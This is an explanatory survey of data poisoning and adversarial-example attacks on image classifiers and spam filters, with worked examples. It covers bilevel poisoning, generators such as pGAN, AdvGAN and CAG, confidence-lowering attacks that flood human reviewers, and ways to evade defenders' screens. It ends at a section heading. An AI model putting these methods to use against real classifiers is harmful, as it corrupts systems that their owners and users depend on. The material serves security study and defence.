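# Data poisoning of classifiers with generated adversarial inputs

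## What is data poisoning, and what does a generator add?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. An attacker adds examples to the training set or alters existing ones, so that the trained system makes specific mistakes the attacker chose, or just more mistakes. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier might label an email as spam or legitimate, or a scanned numeral as one of the ten digits. In early work, researchers wrote poisoned examples by hand or computed them one at a time. Since 2017 they have also trained neural networks, called generators, to produce them in bulk.

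### How a classifier learns

An image classifier today is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic steps whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. Given an image, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of these results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.67.

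Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. For classifiers, the loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. In the example above, it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The gradient of the loss lists how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes. Training consists of computing the gradient on a batch of labelled examples, moving every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating thousands of times.

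All of this depends on the assumption that a classifier's training data and the data it later classifies come from the same distribution. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) centres its analysis on this assumption, which anyone who controls part of the training data can break.

An attacker can also leave the training data alone and attack the finished classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks at training time, which include poisoning, from attacks at deployment time. The best-known deployment attack is the adversarial example, an input changed, usually slightly, so that a trained classifier misjudges it. This attack doesn't change the classifier's parameters. Poisoning does, and it mostly leaves the test input as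 it was, so the damage can appear long after the attacker has gone.

### A worked example

The smallest case uses points on a number line. Class A has training examples at 0, 1 and 2, and class B has them at 8, 9 and 10. Suppose training averages each class and puts the boundary midway between the two averages. The averages are 1 and 9, so the boundary falls at 5, and the classifier assigns an input at 6 to B.

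Now the attacker inserts one example at 13 and labels it A. The average of A rises to (0 + 1 + 2 + 13)/4 = 4, the boundary moves to 6.5, and the classifier now labels the unchanged input at 6 as A. The six original examples still fall on their correct sides, so an owner who tested only on them would find nothing wrong. But the poison is conspicuous because it is eleven units from the nearest genuine A, on the far side of class B. A poison at 4 labelled A looks much more ordinary, but it moves the boundary only to 5.375, too little to change the label of the input at 6.

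In general, one poison at position p puts the boundary at (39 + p)/8. The boundary shifts further as p increases, without limit, and p must exceed 9 to move it past the input at 6. An attacker who wants to stay inconspicuous can instead use more poisons at less extreme positions. Seven poisons scattered evenly around 4 move the boundary to 6.05, though that is more than twice the number of examples class A originally had.

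### From spam filters to neural networks

The first targets of data poisoning were security programs that kept retraining on data outsiders could send them. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known attack to 2006, against software that derived signatures for computer worms, but attacks on spam filters may have come earlier. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the evidence on Bayesian filters, which score a message by how often its words appeared in past spam and past legitimate mail. Companies selling other kinds of filter said that poisoning worked, while makers of Bayesian filters said that it did not. But in 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd had added common English words to the spam that a filter trained and tested on. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

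Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack, flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained a single nonsense word. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 of 3,417 real spams delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable".

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They sent it emails containing an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The filter's owner correctly labelled these as spam and trained on them, so ordinary words began to count against legitimate mail. With 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the filter misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it on. This percentage understates how much text the attack used, because each email was so long. At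 2% of the messages, the attack emails held about seven times as many words as all the original mail. In a second version, the attacker targeted one expected email, such as a rival's bid for a contract, by sending spam full of the words it was likely to contain. An attacker who guessed just 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the target emails.

These attacks relied on the arithmetic of one kind of filter. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) calculated the poisoned input instead of designing it by hand. They took an image of one handwritten digit, labelled it as another, and changed its pixels step by step along the gradient that raised the machine's error on separate validation images. A 7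 labelled as a 1 slowly straightened at the bottom until it resembled a 1. In the runs they showed, a single such image among 100 training images raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well beyond what the wrong label alone had done. For the simplest, linear kind of machine, they had to limit how far the poisoned input could move, because the error kept rising with distance, as it does on the number line.

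*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) then extended the gradient approach to neural networks and described how poison could arrive in practice. A malicious user can give a system wrong feedback over time. Poison can also enter through the sources that malware collectors rely on, such as decoy machines and public scanning services like VirusTotal, where labelling errors are already common.

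### The two-level problem

The number line and the support vector machine are instances of one mathematical problem. Let D be the clean training set, P the poison, V a set of clean validation examples, and L(S, θ) the loss on a set S of a classifier with parameters θ. The attacker's problem is then:

choose P to maximise L(V, θ(P)), where θ(P) is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ).

At the lower level, the victim trains as usual without knowing that P is there, while at the upper level the attacker anticipates that training when choosing P. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes this as a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which a leader moves first and a follower responds as well as possible.

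To improve the poison using gradients, the attacker must know how a change to P alters the clean loss. P affects that loss only through the trained parameters, so by the chain rule the gradient is the derivative of the clean loss with respect to the parameters times the derivative of the parameters with respect to the poison. The first factor is routine to compute. On the number line, the second is also easy, because the boundary moves one eighth as far as the poison. For a support vector machine, Biggio and colleagues derived the second factor from the conditions that the optimal boundary must satisfy.

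A deep network offers no such shortcut. The exact expression for the second factor involves the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column for every parameter, so a network with a million parameters needs a matrix with a trillion entries. The expression also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but the loss of a deep network has many low points, and where training stops depends on its random start. Because every change to the poison changes the trained network, an exact solution would also require retraining to completion after each change. Researchers therefore use approximations. The back-gradient method follows a limited number of training steps rather than all of them. Other methods hold the network fixed and look for poison whose gradient would move the parameters in the direction the attacker wants.

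Even the approximations can be slow. Lu and colleagues ran the back-gradient attack on the full MNIST collection of handwritten digits with a poison budget of 3%. The attack on a small convolutional network, the standard type for images, took 2,153 hours (about 90 days) and lowered accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. The method looked stronger in earlier tests partly because they used only 1,000 training images. Lu and colleagues found that both this attack and the one on support vector machines weakened as the training set grew, if the share of poison stayed constant.

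### Speed, scale and realism

With a generator, the attacker trains one network to output poisons, instead of adjusting the pixels of each poison separately, and then runs it as often as needed. *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea. Its baseline method slightly changed each input value in turn, 784 of them for an MNIST digit, and measured the effect on the loss. Its generator was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, trained using the attacked network's loss and gradients. The generator produced poisons up to 239 times faster than the baseline, though much of the speedup comes from the baseline being slow, and each attack did slightly less damage.

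The comparison by Lu and colleagues is more informative, because they set their own generator against the back-gradient method on three kinds of classifier.

| Classifier (MNIST, 3% poison) | Clean accuracy | Back-gradient: accuracy lost, time | Generator: accuracy lost, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.53 points, 27 hours | 2.79 points, 1.1 hours |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.37 points, 239 hours | 1.50 points, 15 hours |
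| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.09 points, 2,153 hours | 1.11 points, 75 hours |

Some of the gain comes from a better optimisation method rather than from the generator. The gain in scale does come from the generator, because its running time does not grow with the number of poisons, whereas older methods built them one after another. The damage was still modest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the generator reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a larger network, by 5.54 points after 162 hours of computation spread over eight graphics processors.

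A generator can also make poison more realistic. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) observed that two-level attacks with no constraint on appearance tend to produce outliers, like the poison at 13, which a defender can throw out. Their generator, pGAN, is also trained to fool a discriminator, a second network trained to tell poison from genuine data. A single setting controls the balance between concealment and damage.

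Even with a generator, an attacker typically needs to know something about the target model, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*. Yang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the model's exact parameters. Muñoz-González and colleagues also assumed complete knowledge, but called this unrealistic for most practical cases and suggested training the generator against a surrogate, the attacker's own substitute for the target model.

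### What attackers want and what they control

The lower level of the problem is the same for every attack, while the upper-level objective depends on the attacker's aim. Availability poisoning maximises the loss on clean data in general, to make the classifier useless. Targeted poisoning minimises the loss on one test input paired with a wrong label, both chosen by the attacker. A backdoor attack seeks a low loss both on clean inputs with their correct labels and on inputs carrying a trigger, such as a small patch, with the attacker's label. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. They also note that routine accuracy checks usually detect availability poisoning. A targeted or backdoored classifier can pass those checks because it errs only where the attacker wants it to.

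Most lists omit a fourth aim, which is to lower the classifier's confidence. The attacker minimises the probability of the top answer, whether or not the answer changes. An early example is SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each message from 0 to 1 and by default marks anything above 0.15 and up to 0.9 as "unsure". An attack can push legitimate mail into that band without getting it classed as spam. Nelson and colleagues counted this as nearly as bad for the user as an outright error, because a filter that marks every message "unsure" saves the user no time.

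Papers differ widely in what they let the attacker control, and their results are hard to compare without checking this first.

Labels matter most for concealing the poison. An attacker who controls them can label an image of a 7 as a 1. In clean-label attacks, someone else assigns the labels, as when antivirus software labels files that strangers submit, and the poison has to work with a label that looks correct to a person.

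Some attackers can only add new images, while others can alter images already in the training set, often within a limit on how much each pixel can change. Lu and colleagues regard alteration as the less realistic assumption for an outsider, who would have to break into the victim's database. It is realistic for the data's owner, who may want to make the data unlearnable before publishing it. The poison budget ranges from a single example to the entire training set.

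Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data and the classifier's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the network's design but not its parameters.

### Three meanings of "filter"

A spam filter is a classifier, so an attacker can poison it. Research on images uses the word "filter" in three other ways. An image filter is an operation, such as a blur, that computes each pixel from its neighbours, and an attacker can use one to make poison. In a selection step, which some papers also call filtering, the attacker scores a batch of generated candidates and keeps only the most effective. A defender's filter, or screen, works against both by rejecting suspicious examples before training.

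Screens use different criteria. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested their poison against a screen that measured how far each example lay from trusted examples of its class. On the number line, such a screen would reject the poison at 13 and probably admit the one at 4. Nelson and colleagues proposed a screen that trains the classifier with and without each new message and rejects any message that makes the results markedly worse. If the test set were the six original points, this screen would admit the poison at 13, because the damage is between 5 and 6.5 and none of the six points lies there.

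## How can a network learn to change a classifier's answer or lower its confidence?

Fooling a classifier after training is easier than poisoning it during training, because its parameters no longer change, which removes the lower level of the two-level problem. Researchers began building generators for this simpler task at about the same time as the first poison generators, and the two kinds of generator share much of their design.

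### Searching for each image or training once

An attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to an image's pixels instead of the classifier's parameters, and follow it to an adversarial example. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, moving every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back within the permitted range after each one. The single step is quick but fairly weak. PGD is stronger, but the attacker has to repeat the whole process for every image.

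A generator does the expensive work in advance. The attacker trains it as follows:

1. The generator takes a batch of ordinary images and outputs a perturbation, or change, for each.
2. The attacker limits the size of each perturbation and adds it to its image.
3. The fixed classifier processes the altered images, and a loss measures how far its outputs are from the attacker's goal.
4. The gradient of that loss passes back through the classifier to the generator, and only the generator's parameters change.

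The attacker chooses the generator's parameters θ to minimise the average of ℓ(F(x + G(x, θ))) over many images x, where F is the fixed classifier, G is the generator and ℓ is the attacker's loss. After training, the attacker can discard the classifier and run the generator once per image.

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, built such a generator for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It changed the Inception-v3 classifier's answer on 98.3% of images without changing any pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. When they trained generators for ten randomly picked target classes, the classifier gave the intended answer 89.1% of the time on average. Generating each perturbation took 0.28 milliseconds.

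How much time a generator saves depends on the method it replaces. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, reported that their generator, AdvGAN, made 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds. The fast gradient sign method took 0.06 seconds, and a search that optimised each image took more than three hours. Phan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *CAG*, compared their generator with PGD on CIFAR-10. The generator altered 10,000 images in 1.44 seconds and made the classifier give the attacker's chosen wrong answer for 97.29% of them, while PGD took almost 13 minutes and succeeded on 99.56%. None of these times includes training the generator, so the saving only matters to an attacker with many images to alter.

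The generator can also learn a single pattern that works across many images. Poursaeed and colleagues trained a version that ignored the input image, and adding its fixed pattern to photographs produced the chosen answer 52.0% of the time on average. The pattern contained shapes resembling the target class.

### Keeping the change small

Without a limit, the generator could paint a picture of the target class over the original. Researchers therefore set a perturbation bound, ε, which is the most any pixel may change. Poursaeed and colleagues enforced it by shrinking the whole perturbation whenever its largest value exceeded ε, but one extreme pixel then weakens the changes to all the others.

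A common alternative treats each pixel separately, using the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the generator's raw output for a pixel is f, the change to that pixel is

δ = ε · tanh(f).

Multiplying the tanh of the generator's raw output by ε keeps the change to each pixel within ε. With ε set at 8 levels, a raw output of 0.5 becomes a change of 3.7 levels, and an output of 3 becomes 7.96. In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) prefer this to clipping the change at the bound because it gives smoother gradients. When a change is clipped, a slightly different raw output doesn't affect it, so the gradient is zero and the generator learns nothing from that pixel. The slope of tanh gets small but never reaches zero. With either method, the attacker must still clip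 the finished image so that every pixel stays between black and full brightness.

Xiao and colleagues used a softer limit, adding a penalty to the loss when the perturbation's overall size exceeds a set value. They also trained the generator to fool a discriminator, as in pGAN. On MNIST digits, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the discriminator and 91.1% without it. Poursaeed and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they added a similar term while training a single pattern for all images.

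### Losses for three goals

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the logits 4, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2% after rounding. A perturbation that changes the logits to 2, 1.5 and 1 cuts the confidence to 51% without changing the answer. One that changes them to 1, 3 and 0 makes the classifier choose the second class with 84% confidence.

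An attacker who wants any wrong answer tries to raise the classifier's ordinary loss, −ln p₁, where p₁ is the predicted probability of the correct class. Because training software minimises by convention, Poursaeed and colleagues trained their generator to minimise the negative logarithm of that loss. They found that targeting the class with the lowest predicted probability worked about equally well.

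If the attacker wants the classifier to choose the second class in particular, the network minimises the loss −ln p₂. To lower the classifier's confidence, the network can minimise the gap between the top two probabilities, p₁ − p₂.

| Logits | Probabilities | Any wrong class: raise −ln p₁ | Second class: lower −ln p₂ | Low confidence: lower p₁ − p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 94%, 5%, 2% | 0.07 | 3.07 | 0.89 |
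| 2, 1.5, 1 | 51%, 31%, 19% | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.20 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 11%, 84%, 4% | 2.17 | 0.17 | −0.73 |

As the bottom right entry shows, the gap keeps falling after the answer flips, and by then the classifier is confident again, but in the wrong class. An attack meant only to lower confidence must therefore also require the answer to stay the same.

Another way to lower confidence is to flatten the whole output, for instance by minimising the average of −ln p over all classes, which is lowest when every class has the same probability. This can lower confidence much further than closing the gap between the top two classes. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have no gap between the top two, but the confidence is still 50%. A flat output has a confidence of 33% with three classes and 1% with 100.

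Many attacks that aim to change the answer compare raw scores instead of probabilities. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019) gives the loss for a target class t as

max(largest other score − score of t, −κ).

If the scores are the logits in the table and the target is the second class, the difference is 3 for the first row, 0.5 for the second and −2 for the third. κ sets the lead beyond which the generator gains nothing by pushing the target further ahead. A tie is enough when κ is zero, while a larger κ leaves a margin, which can help when the attacker trains against a surrogate whose boundaries differ slightly from the real classifier's.

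### One generator for every class

Each early generator could target only one class, so an attacker who wanted to choose any ImageNet class would have needed to train 1,000 of them, taking up about 30 gigabytes. Phan and colleagues instead built a single generator, CAG, that takes the target class as an input. It receives the image, a learned grid of numbers for the image's true class, and another grid for the target class. During training, the target changes at random from image to image, and the grids are adjusted together with the generator. The whole system takes up 222 megabytes, most of it for the grids.

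CAG also receives a map of the regions that most influence the classifier's answer, and its loss has a second term that keeps this map similar after the attack. This is meant to put the perturbation on the object itself, where a defender can't blur or replace pixels without losing the object. Training drops a random part of each perturbation so that the attack doesn't depend on details specific to one classifier.

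On ImageNet, with targets drawn from all 1,000 classes, CAG produced the chosen answer 97.1% of the time on the three classifiers it had trained against and 93.4% of the time on three others. The unseen classifiers were closely related to the known ones. For example, training used the 18-layer version of ResNet and the test used the 34-layer version. The 93.4% success rate is therefore not strong evidence that the attack transfers to unknown models.

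Yang, Dong and colleagues ran a harder test, with one surrogate model and six diverse victim models, and found that a single generator became less effective as the number of target classes grew. They attributed this to the generator's limited capacity and to interference between similar targets. They then split the 1,000 classes among 10 to 20 generators, giving each one classes that were as different from one another as possible. With this change, the average success rate was 29.1%, well above earlier methods but far below 93%.

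An attacker who can query the victim can raise the attack's success rate by improving the surrogate. Xiao and colleagues first trained a surrogate to copy a ResNet's answers on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and the resulting attack succeeded only 10.3% of the time. They then alternated between updating the generator and querying the victim with the generator's latest images, so that the surrogate learned how the victim responded to those images. Success rose to 78.5%. AdvGAN succeeded far less often, between 5.6% and 29.5% of the time, when the victim had trained on adversarial examples and the attacker had prepared for an undefended version of it.

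### Attacks that leave the answer alone

Many systems act on a classifier's answer only if its confidence passes a threshold, and send the remaining cases to a person. With a threshold of 80%, the system would automatically accept the answer for the example image at 94% confidence. If a perturbation cut the confidence to 51%, the image would go to a reviewer, even though the answer is still correct. An attacker who does this to thousands of images uses up the reviewers' time, much as the spam attack filled SpamBayes's "unsure" folder. The reverse attack raises confidence in wrong answers so that no reviewer looks at them.

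Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested both raising and lowering a classifier's confidence. To lower it, they used the gap between the top two probabilities as the loss. Their main attack needs no access to the classifier's parameters. It makes a random change to the image, queries the classifier, and keeps the change only if the gap has narrowed and the answer is the same. It stops when the gap is below 0.01 or the queries run out. The attack has to repeat this search for each image. An attacker could instead train a generator on the same loss, but Obadinma and colleagues did not try that.

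The attack was tested on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a newer design that relates distant parts of an image to each other), using three image collections. Average confidence fell sharply in all six combinations of classifier and image collection, while accuracy did not change, as intended.

| Images | ResNet-50: confidence before and after | Vision transformer: confidence before and after |
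|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 91.6%, 46.5% | 88.2%, 40.4% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 93.6%, 60.5% | 82.5%, 53.6% |
| German traffic signs | 98.0%, 59.1% | 92.2%, 49.8% |

The attack needed few queries, with a median of between 43 and 274 per image. Obadinma and colleagues measured the damage with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the error rose from 0.05 to 0.54.

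A combined attack, which lowered confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones, reached 0.61. The theoretical maximum was 0.99, and the researchers attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attempts. Their choice of loss probably contributed too, because the search ends once the top two classes have almost equal confidence, which can happen with both near 50%. The maximum assumes that confidence in every right answer falls to 1%.

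Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that started near 90%, the ResNet-50 attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to cut confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it to 99%. Softmax explains at least part of this difference. Going from 90% to 80% lowers the odds in favour of the top class from 9:1 to 4:1, while going from 90% to 99% raises them to 99:1, a change about three times as large on the logarithmic scale of the logits.

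These attacks are also harder to detect than ordinary ones. Obadinma and colleagues tried three detectors and scored them on a scale where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. On CIFAR-100, the detectors scored from 90 to 100 against the standard version of the query attack, and 54, 71 and 90 against the version that lowered confidence. The detectors did much better on traffic signs when the attacker used the classifier's gradients, scoring from 89 to 95.

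The defences' results varied more. Under the combined attack on CIFAR-100, dividing all logits by one fitted number, the usual way to correct confidence, left the ResNet-50's calibration error at 0.64. Training on adversarial examples brought the error to 0.43 but lowered accuracy by nine points. The researchers' own method did best, at 0.22. It raises low confidence scores on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right. But it can't distinguish attacked images from truly ambiguous ones, so it raises the scores of both, which is a problem for a system that uses low scores to decide what a person should check.

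### Poisoning confidence and guarantees

All the attacks so far in this section alter the input to a trained classifier. There is much less evidence on poisoning that targets confidence. The most detailed experiments concern a related guarantee, that small changes to an input will not change the answer.

One way to obtain such a guarantee is randomized smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, one can prove that no change below a certain size, the certified radius, would overturn it. The radius is

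r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.25, a vote of 98% to 2% gives a radius of 0.51, and a vote of 60% to 40% gives 0.06. The answer is the same in both cases, so the radius behaves much like confidence.

*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) puts the certified radius at the upper level of the two-level problem and training with noise at the lower level. On the number line, suppose an attacker moves the class A training examples from 0, 1 and 2 to −1, 0 and 1. Their average drops to 0 and the boundary moves from 5 to 4.5. The classifier still labels every original example correctly, but a clean input at 2 is now 2.5 units from the boundary instead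 of 3. For a linear classifier, that distance is the certified radius. Mehra and colleagues proved that, in one dimension and with a tight limit on the changes, the attacker can do no better than shift one class away from the other in this way.

Against neural networks, the attack slightly altered training images of one class and left the labels correct. On CIFAR-10, no pixel changed by more than 3% of its range. The average certified radius for ships fell from 0.52 to 0.06, and far smaller changes than before could fool the classifier in practice. The radius fell less with two more elaborate training methods, from 0.59 to 0.38 and from 0.50 to 0.27. With the original, simpler method, the smoothed classifier's accuracy on ships also dropped from 86% to 27%, which an owner checking accuracy class by class would notice.

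The attacker also has to know roughly how the victim trains. Mehra and colleagues found that poison designed for ordinary training cut accuracy on the attacked class from 93% to 0.4%, but had almost no effect when the victim trained with noise. Poison designed for one noise-based method also worked against the others.

Mehra and colleagues solved the two-level problem directly, without a generator, and found that ImageNet would take too much computation to attempt. Obadinma and colleagues describe a 2023 attack by Zeng and colleagues in which poison creates a region of high confidence around an input unlike anything the classifier should recognise. This attack, which raises confidence, and the older SpamBayes result show that poisoning can distort how sure a classifier is. However, they provide little evidence about how well a trained generator could lower a modern network's confidence by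 poisoning.

### Why a fooling image is not automatically poison

An input that fools a trained classifier does not by itself damage a classifier trained on it. Take the altered image with logits 1, 3 and 0, whose correct class is the first. If it enters the training set with its correct label, the loss is 2.17, and training moves the parameters towards the right answer. Defenders train on such examples to correct these mistakes. If the image is labelled as the second class, the loss is only 0.17, because the trained network already predicts that class, so training changes the parameters little. A new network with random parameters has not yet learned to predict either class, so it may learn to link both the picture and the perturbation with the wrong one.

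Ding, Thakur and Li (2021), in *AdvFoolGen*, found that the effect of retraining a classifier on generated images depends on how those images are labelled. Their generator makes visibly distorted images and pushes each one towards the two classes to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. They retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 92.4% on such images. With the original labels, the network classified only about 25% of new distorted images correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell markedly. Using ten new labels, one for the distorted version of each class, gave much the same result. With a single new label for all the distorted images, the network classified about 95% of them correctly and still scored 88.05% on ordinary images.

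The original labels did not cause this problem with milder attacks. Ding and colleagues also retrained the classifier on adversarial examples from five other methods, including the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues, and the success rates of those attacks fell from 82–100% to below 10%. A correct label helps when the image still clearly matches it, at least when the training set also contains many clean images.

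## How can a generator make new training points that damage a classifier?

Poisoned images are harder to evaluate than images meant to fool a trained classifier. An attacker can test the latter by checking the classifier's output, but poisoned images take effect only after the classifier has trained on them, and the effect appears in how it labels other images. Each poisoning method therefore needs a way to estimate the damage without retraining the classifier every time.

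*Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) uses "indiscriminate poisoning" for attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy and may add new examples, and "availability attack" for attacks that make small changes to an entire existing dataset. Other papers often use the two terms interchangeably.

### Judging poison by one training step

Yang and colleagues estimated the damage from a single training step. They started with a trained network, gave it one poison with a wrong label, and let it take one step:

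w′ = w − η∇L(x, w).

Here w is the network's parameters, x the poison, L the loss and η the step size. They then measured the updated network's loss on a group of normal images. With only one training step, the chain rule requires second derivatives of the poison's loss, taken once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to the pixels, but no matrix inversion.

Yang and colleagues considered these derivatives too difficult to calculate, so their baseline, the direct gradient method, tested one pixel at a time. After each full pass, they moved every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raised the loss, and repeated this until the loss levelled off. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) point out in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* that software can now calculate the effect of such derivatives with about as much computation as an ordinary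 gradient. A baseline written that way would be much faster.

The generator replaces this pixel-by-pixel search. For MNIST it was an autoencoder that squeezed the 784 pixel values of a digit through two layers of 200 units and expanded them to 784 again. In each round, the generator produced a poison, the network took a training step on it, and the attacker measured two things on the normal images: the loss, and the gradient of that loss with respect to their pixels. The difference between this round's loss and the last round's served as a reward. It determined whether the generator's latest change counted as good or bad, and the gradient supplied the direction of the next one. (Yang and colleagues call the attacked network the discriminator, although it does not tell real data from generated data.)

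This feedback is a heuristic. The gradient shows which changes to the normal images would raise the loss, but the generator can only change the poison. Yang and colleagues give no derivation linking the two kinds of change. The reward does measure the poison's effect, but it is a single number per round.

They compared the two methods on a small MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 96.82% and a small CIFAR-10 network with 71.20%.

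| Images, and number of normal images used to measure the loss | Generator: time per poison, lowest accuracy | Direct gradient: time per poison, lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 3.9 seconds, 16.59% | 346 seconds, 8.84% |
| MNIST, 10 | 3.8 seconds, 16.41% | 4.2 seconds, 9.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 14.4 seconds, 20.74% | 3,448 seconds, 20.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 12.6 seconds, 23.40% | 260 seconds, 20.81% |

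The 239-fold speedup comes from the third row. On MNIST with a group of ten, the direct method took about as long as the generator and did more damage. The generator's advantage is clearer on CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values to test one at a time.

One poison could reduce a network to about 20% accuracy, but the network trained on that poison alone, with no clean images in the same update to counteract it. In one test, even a single unoptimised digit with a wrong label cut the MNIST network's accuracy from 97% to about 70%. Yang and colleagues accepted that regular retraining on a much larger scale could weaken the attack, and proposed an alarm based on unusually high losses.

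A poison that started as a 5 labelled as a 6 still looked like a 5, but one that started as random noise labelled as a 6 turned into a blurry 6. The researchers had expected the most harmful image to look nothing like its label. They tentatively explained the result by suggesting that a pattern with the right overall structure but the wrong details disrupts learning most.

### Making poison resemble genuine data

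That method does nothing to keep the poison inconspicuous. Muñoz-González and colleagues added this constraint in pGAN, which trains three networks together. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image for a label the attacker has chosen. The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image with that label is genuine. The classifier C represents the victim and trains on a mixture of genuine and poisoned images.

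The discriminator's objective, V, is the usual one for such a network:

V = average of ln D(x) over genuine images of the chosen class + average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) over poisons.

The classifier's objective, W, is its training loss with the sign reversed:

W = −[λ · (average loss on poisons) + (1 − λ) · (average loss on genuine images)].

The discriminator maximizes V and the classifier maximizes W, while the generator minimizes the weighted sum αV + (1 − α)W. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much concealment counts relative to damage. The parameter λ, also between 0 and 1, is the share of poison in the classifier's training data while pGAN is being trained. The attacker can later insert a different share into the real training set.

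Training repeats three steps:

1. Update the discriminator four times, using genuine images of the chosen class and new poisons.
2. Update the classifier four times, using genuine images of all classes and new poisons.
3. Update the generator once, using the other two networks' verdicts on its poisons.

Suppose the generator could make either of two poisons labelled 5. The first is clearly a 3. The discriminator gives it a 5% chance of being genuine, and the classifier gives the label 5 a probability of 2%, so the loss is 3.91. The second is an ambiguous scrawl. The discriminator gives it a 45% chance of being genuine, and the classifier gives the label 5 a probability of 30%, so the loss is 1.20. Each poison contributes α ln(1 − D) − (1 − α)λ · loss to the generator's objective, where D is the discriminator's probability that the poison is genuine. The generator is trained to minimise this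 objective.

| α | λ | Obvious 3 | Ambiguous scrawl | Favoured poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | −1.59 | −0.55 | Obvious 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.91 | −0.57 | Obvious 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.22 | −0.59 | Ambiguous scrawl |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | −0.11 | −0.33 | Ambiguous scrawl |

Raising α makes the attack less aggressive, as intended. Lowering λ has the same effect because it shrinks the classifier's part of the objective. In their experiments, Muñoz-González and colleagues found that generators trained with a small λ did little damage. They recommend a large λ even for an attacker who expects to insert only a few poisons.

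The generator's objective also takes a shortcut by maximising the classifier's loss on the poison, although the attacker wants a high loss on clean images. Poison affects the loss on clean images only by changing the classifier's parameters, and pGAN doesn't calculate that effect. The substitute is reasonable if the classifier can fit a 3 labelled as a 5 only by classifying more genuine 3s as 5s. A flexible network might instead memorise the mislabelled example without changing its other predictions.

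A test with two overlapping clouds of points, which a linear classifier had to separate, showed the effect of α. At α = 1 the poison points matched genuine points of the class they were labelled as, and as α fell they moved towards the overlap. At α = 0 they lay far from the genuine points and shifted the classifier's boundary a great deal. When α was above 0, so that concealment carried some weight, the damage in this simple problem was very small.

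### Testing pGAN against a screen

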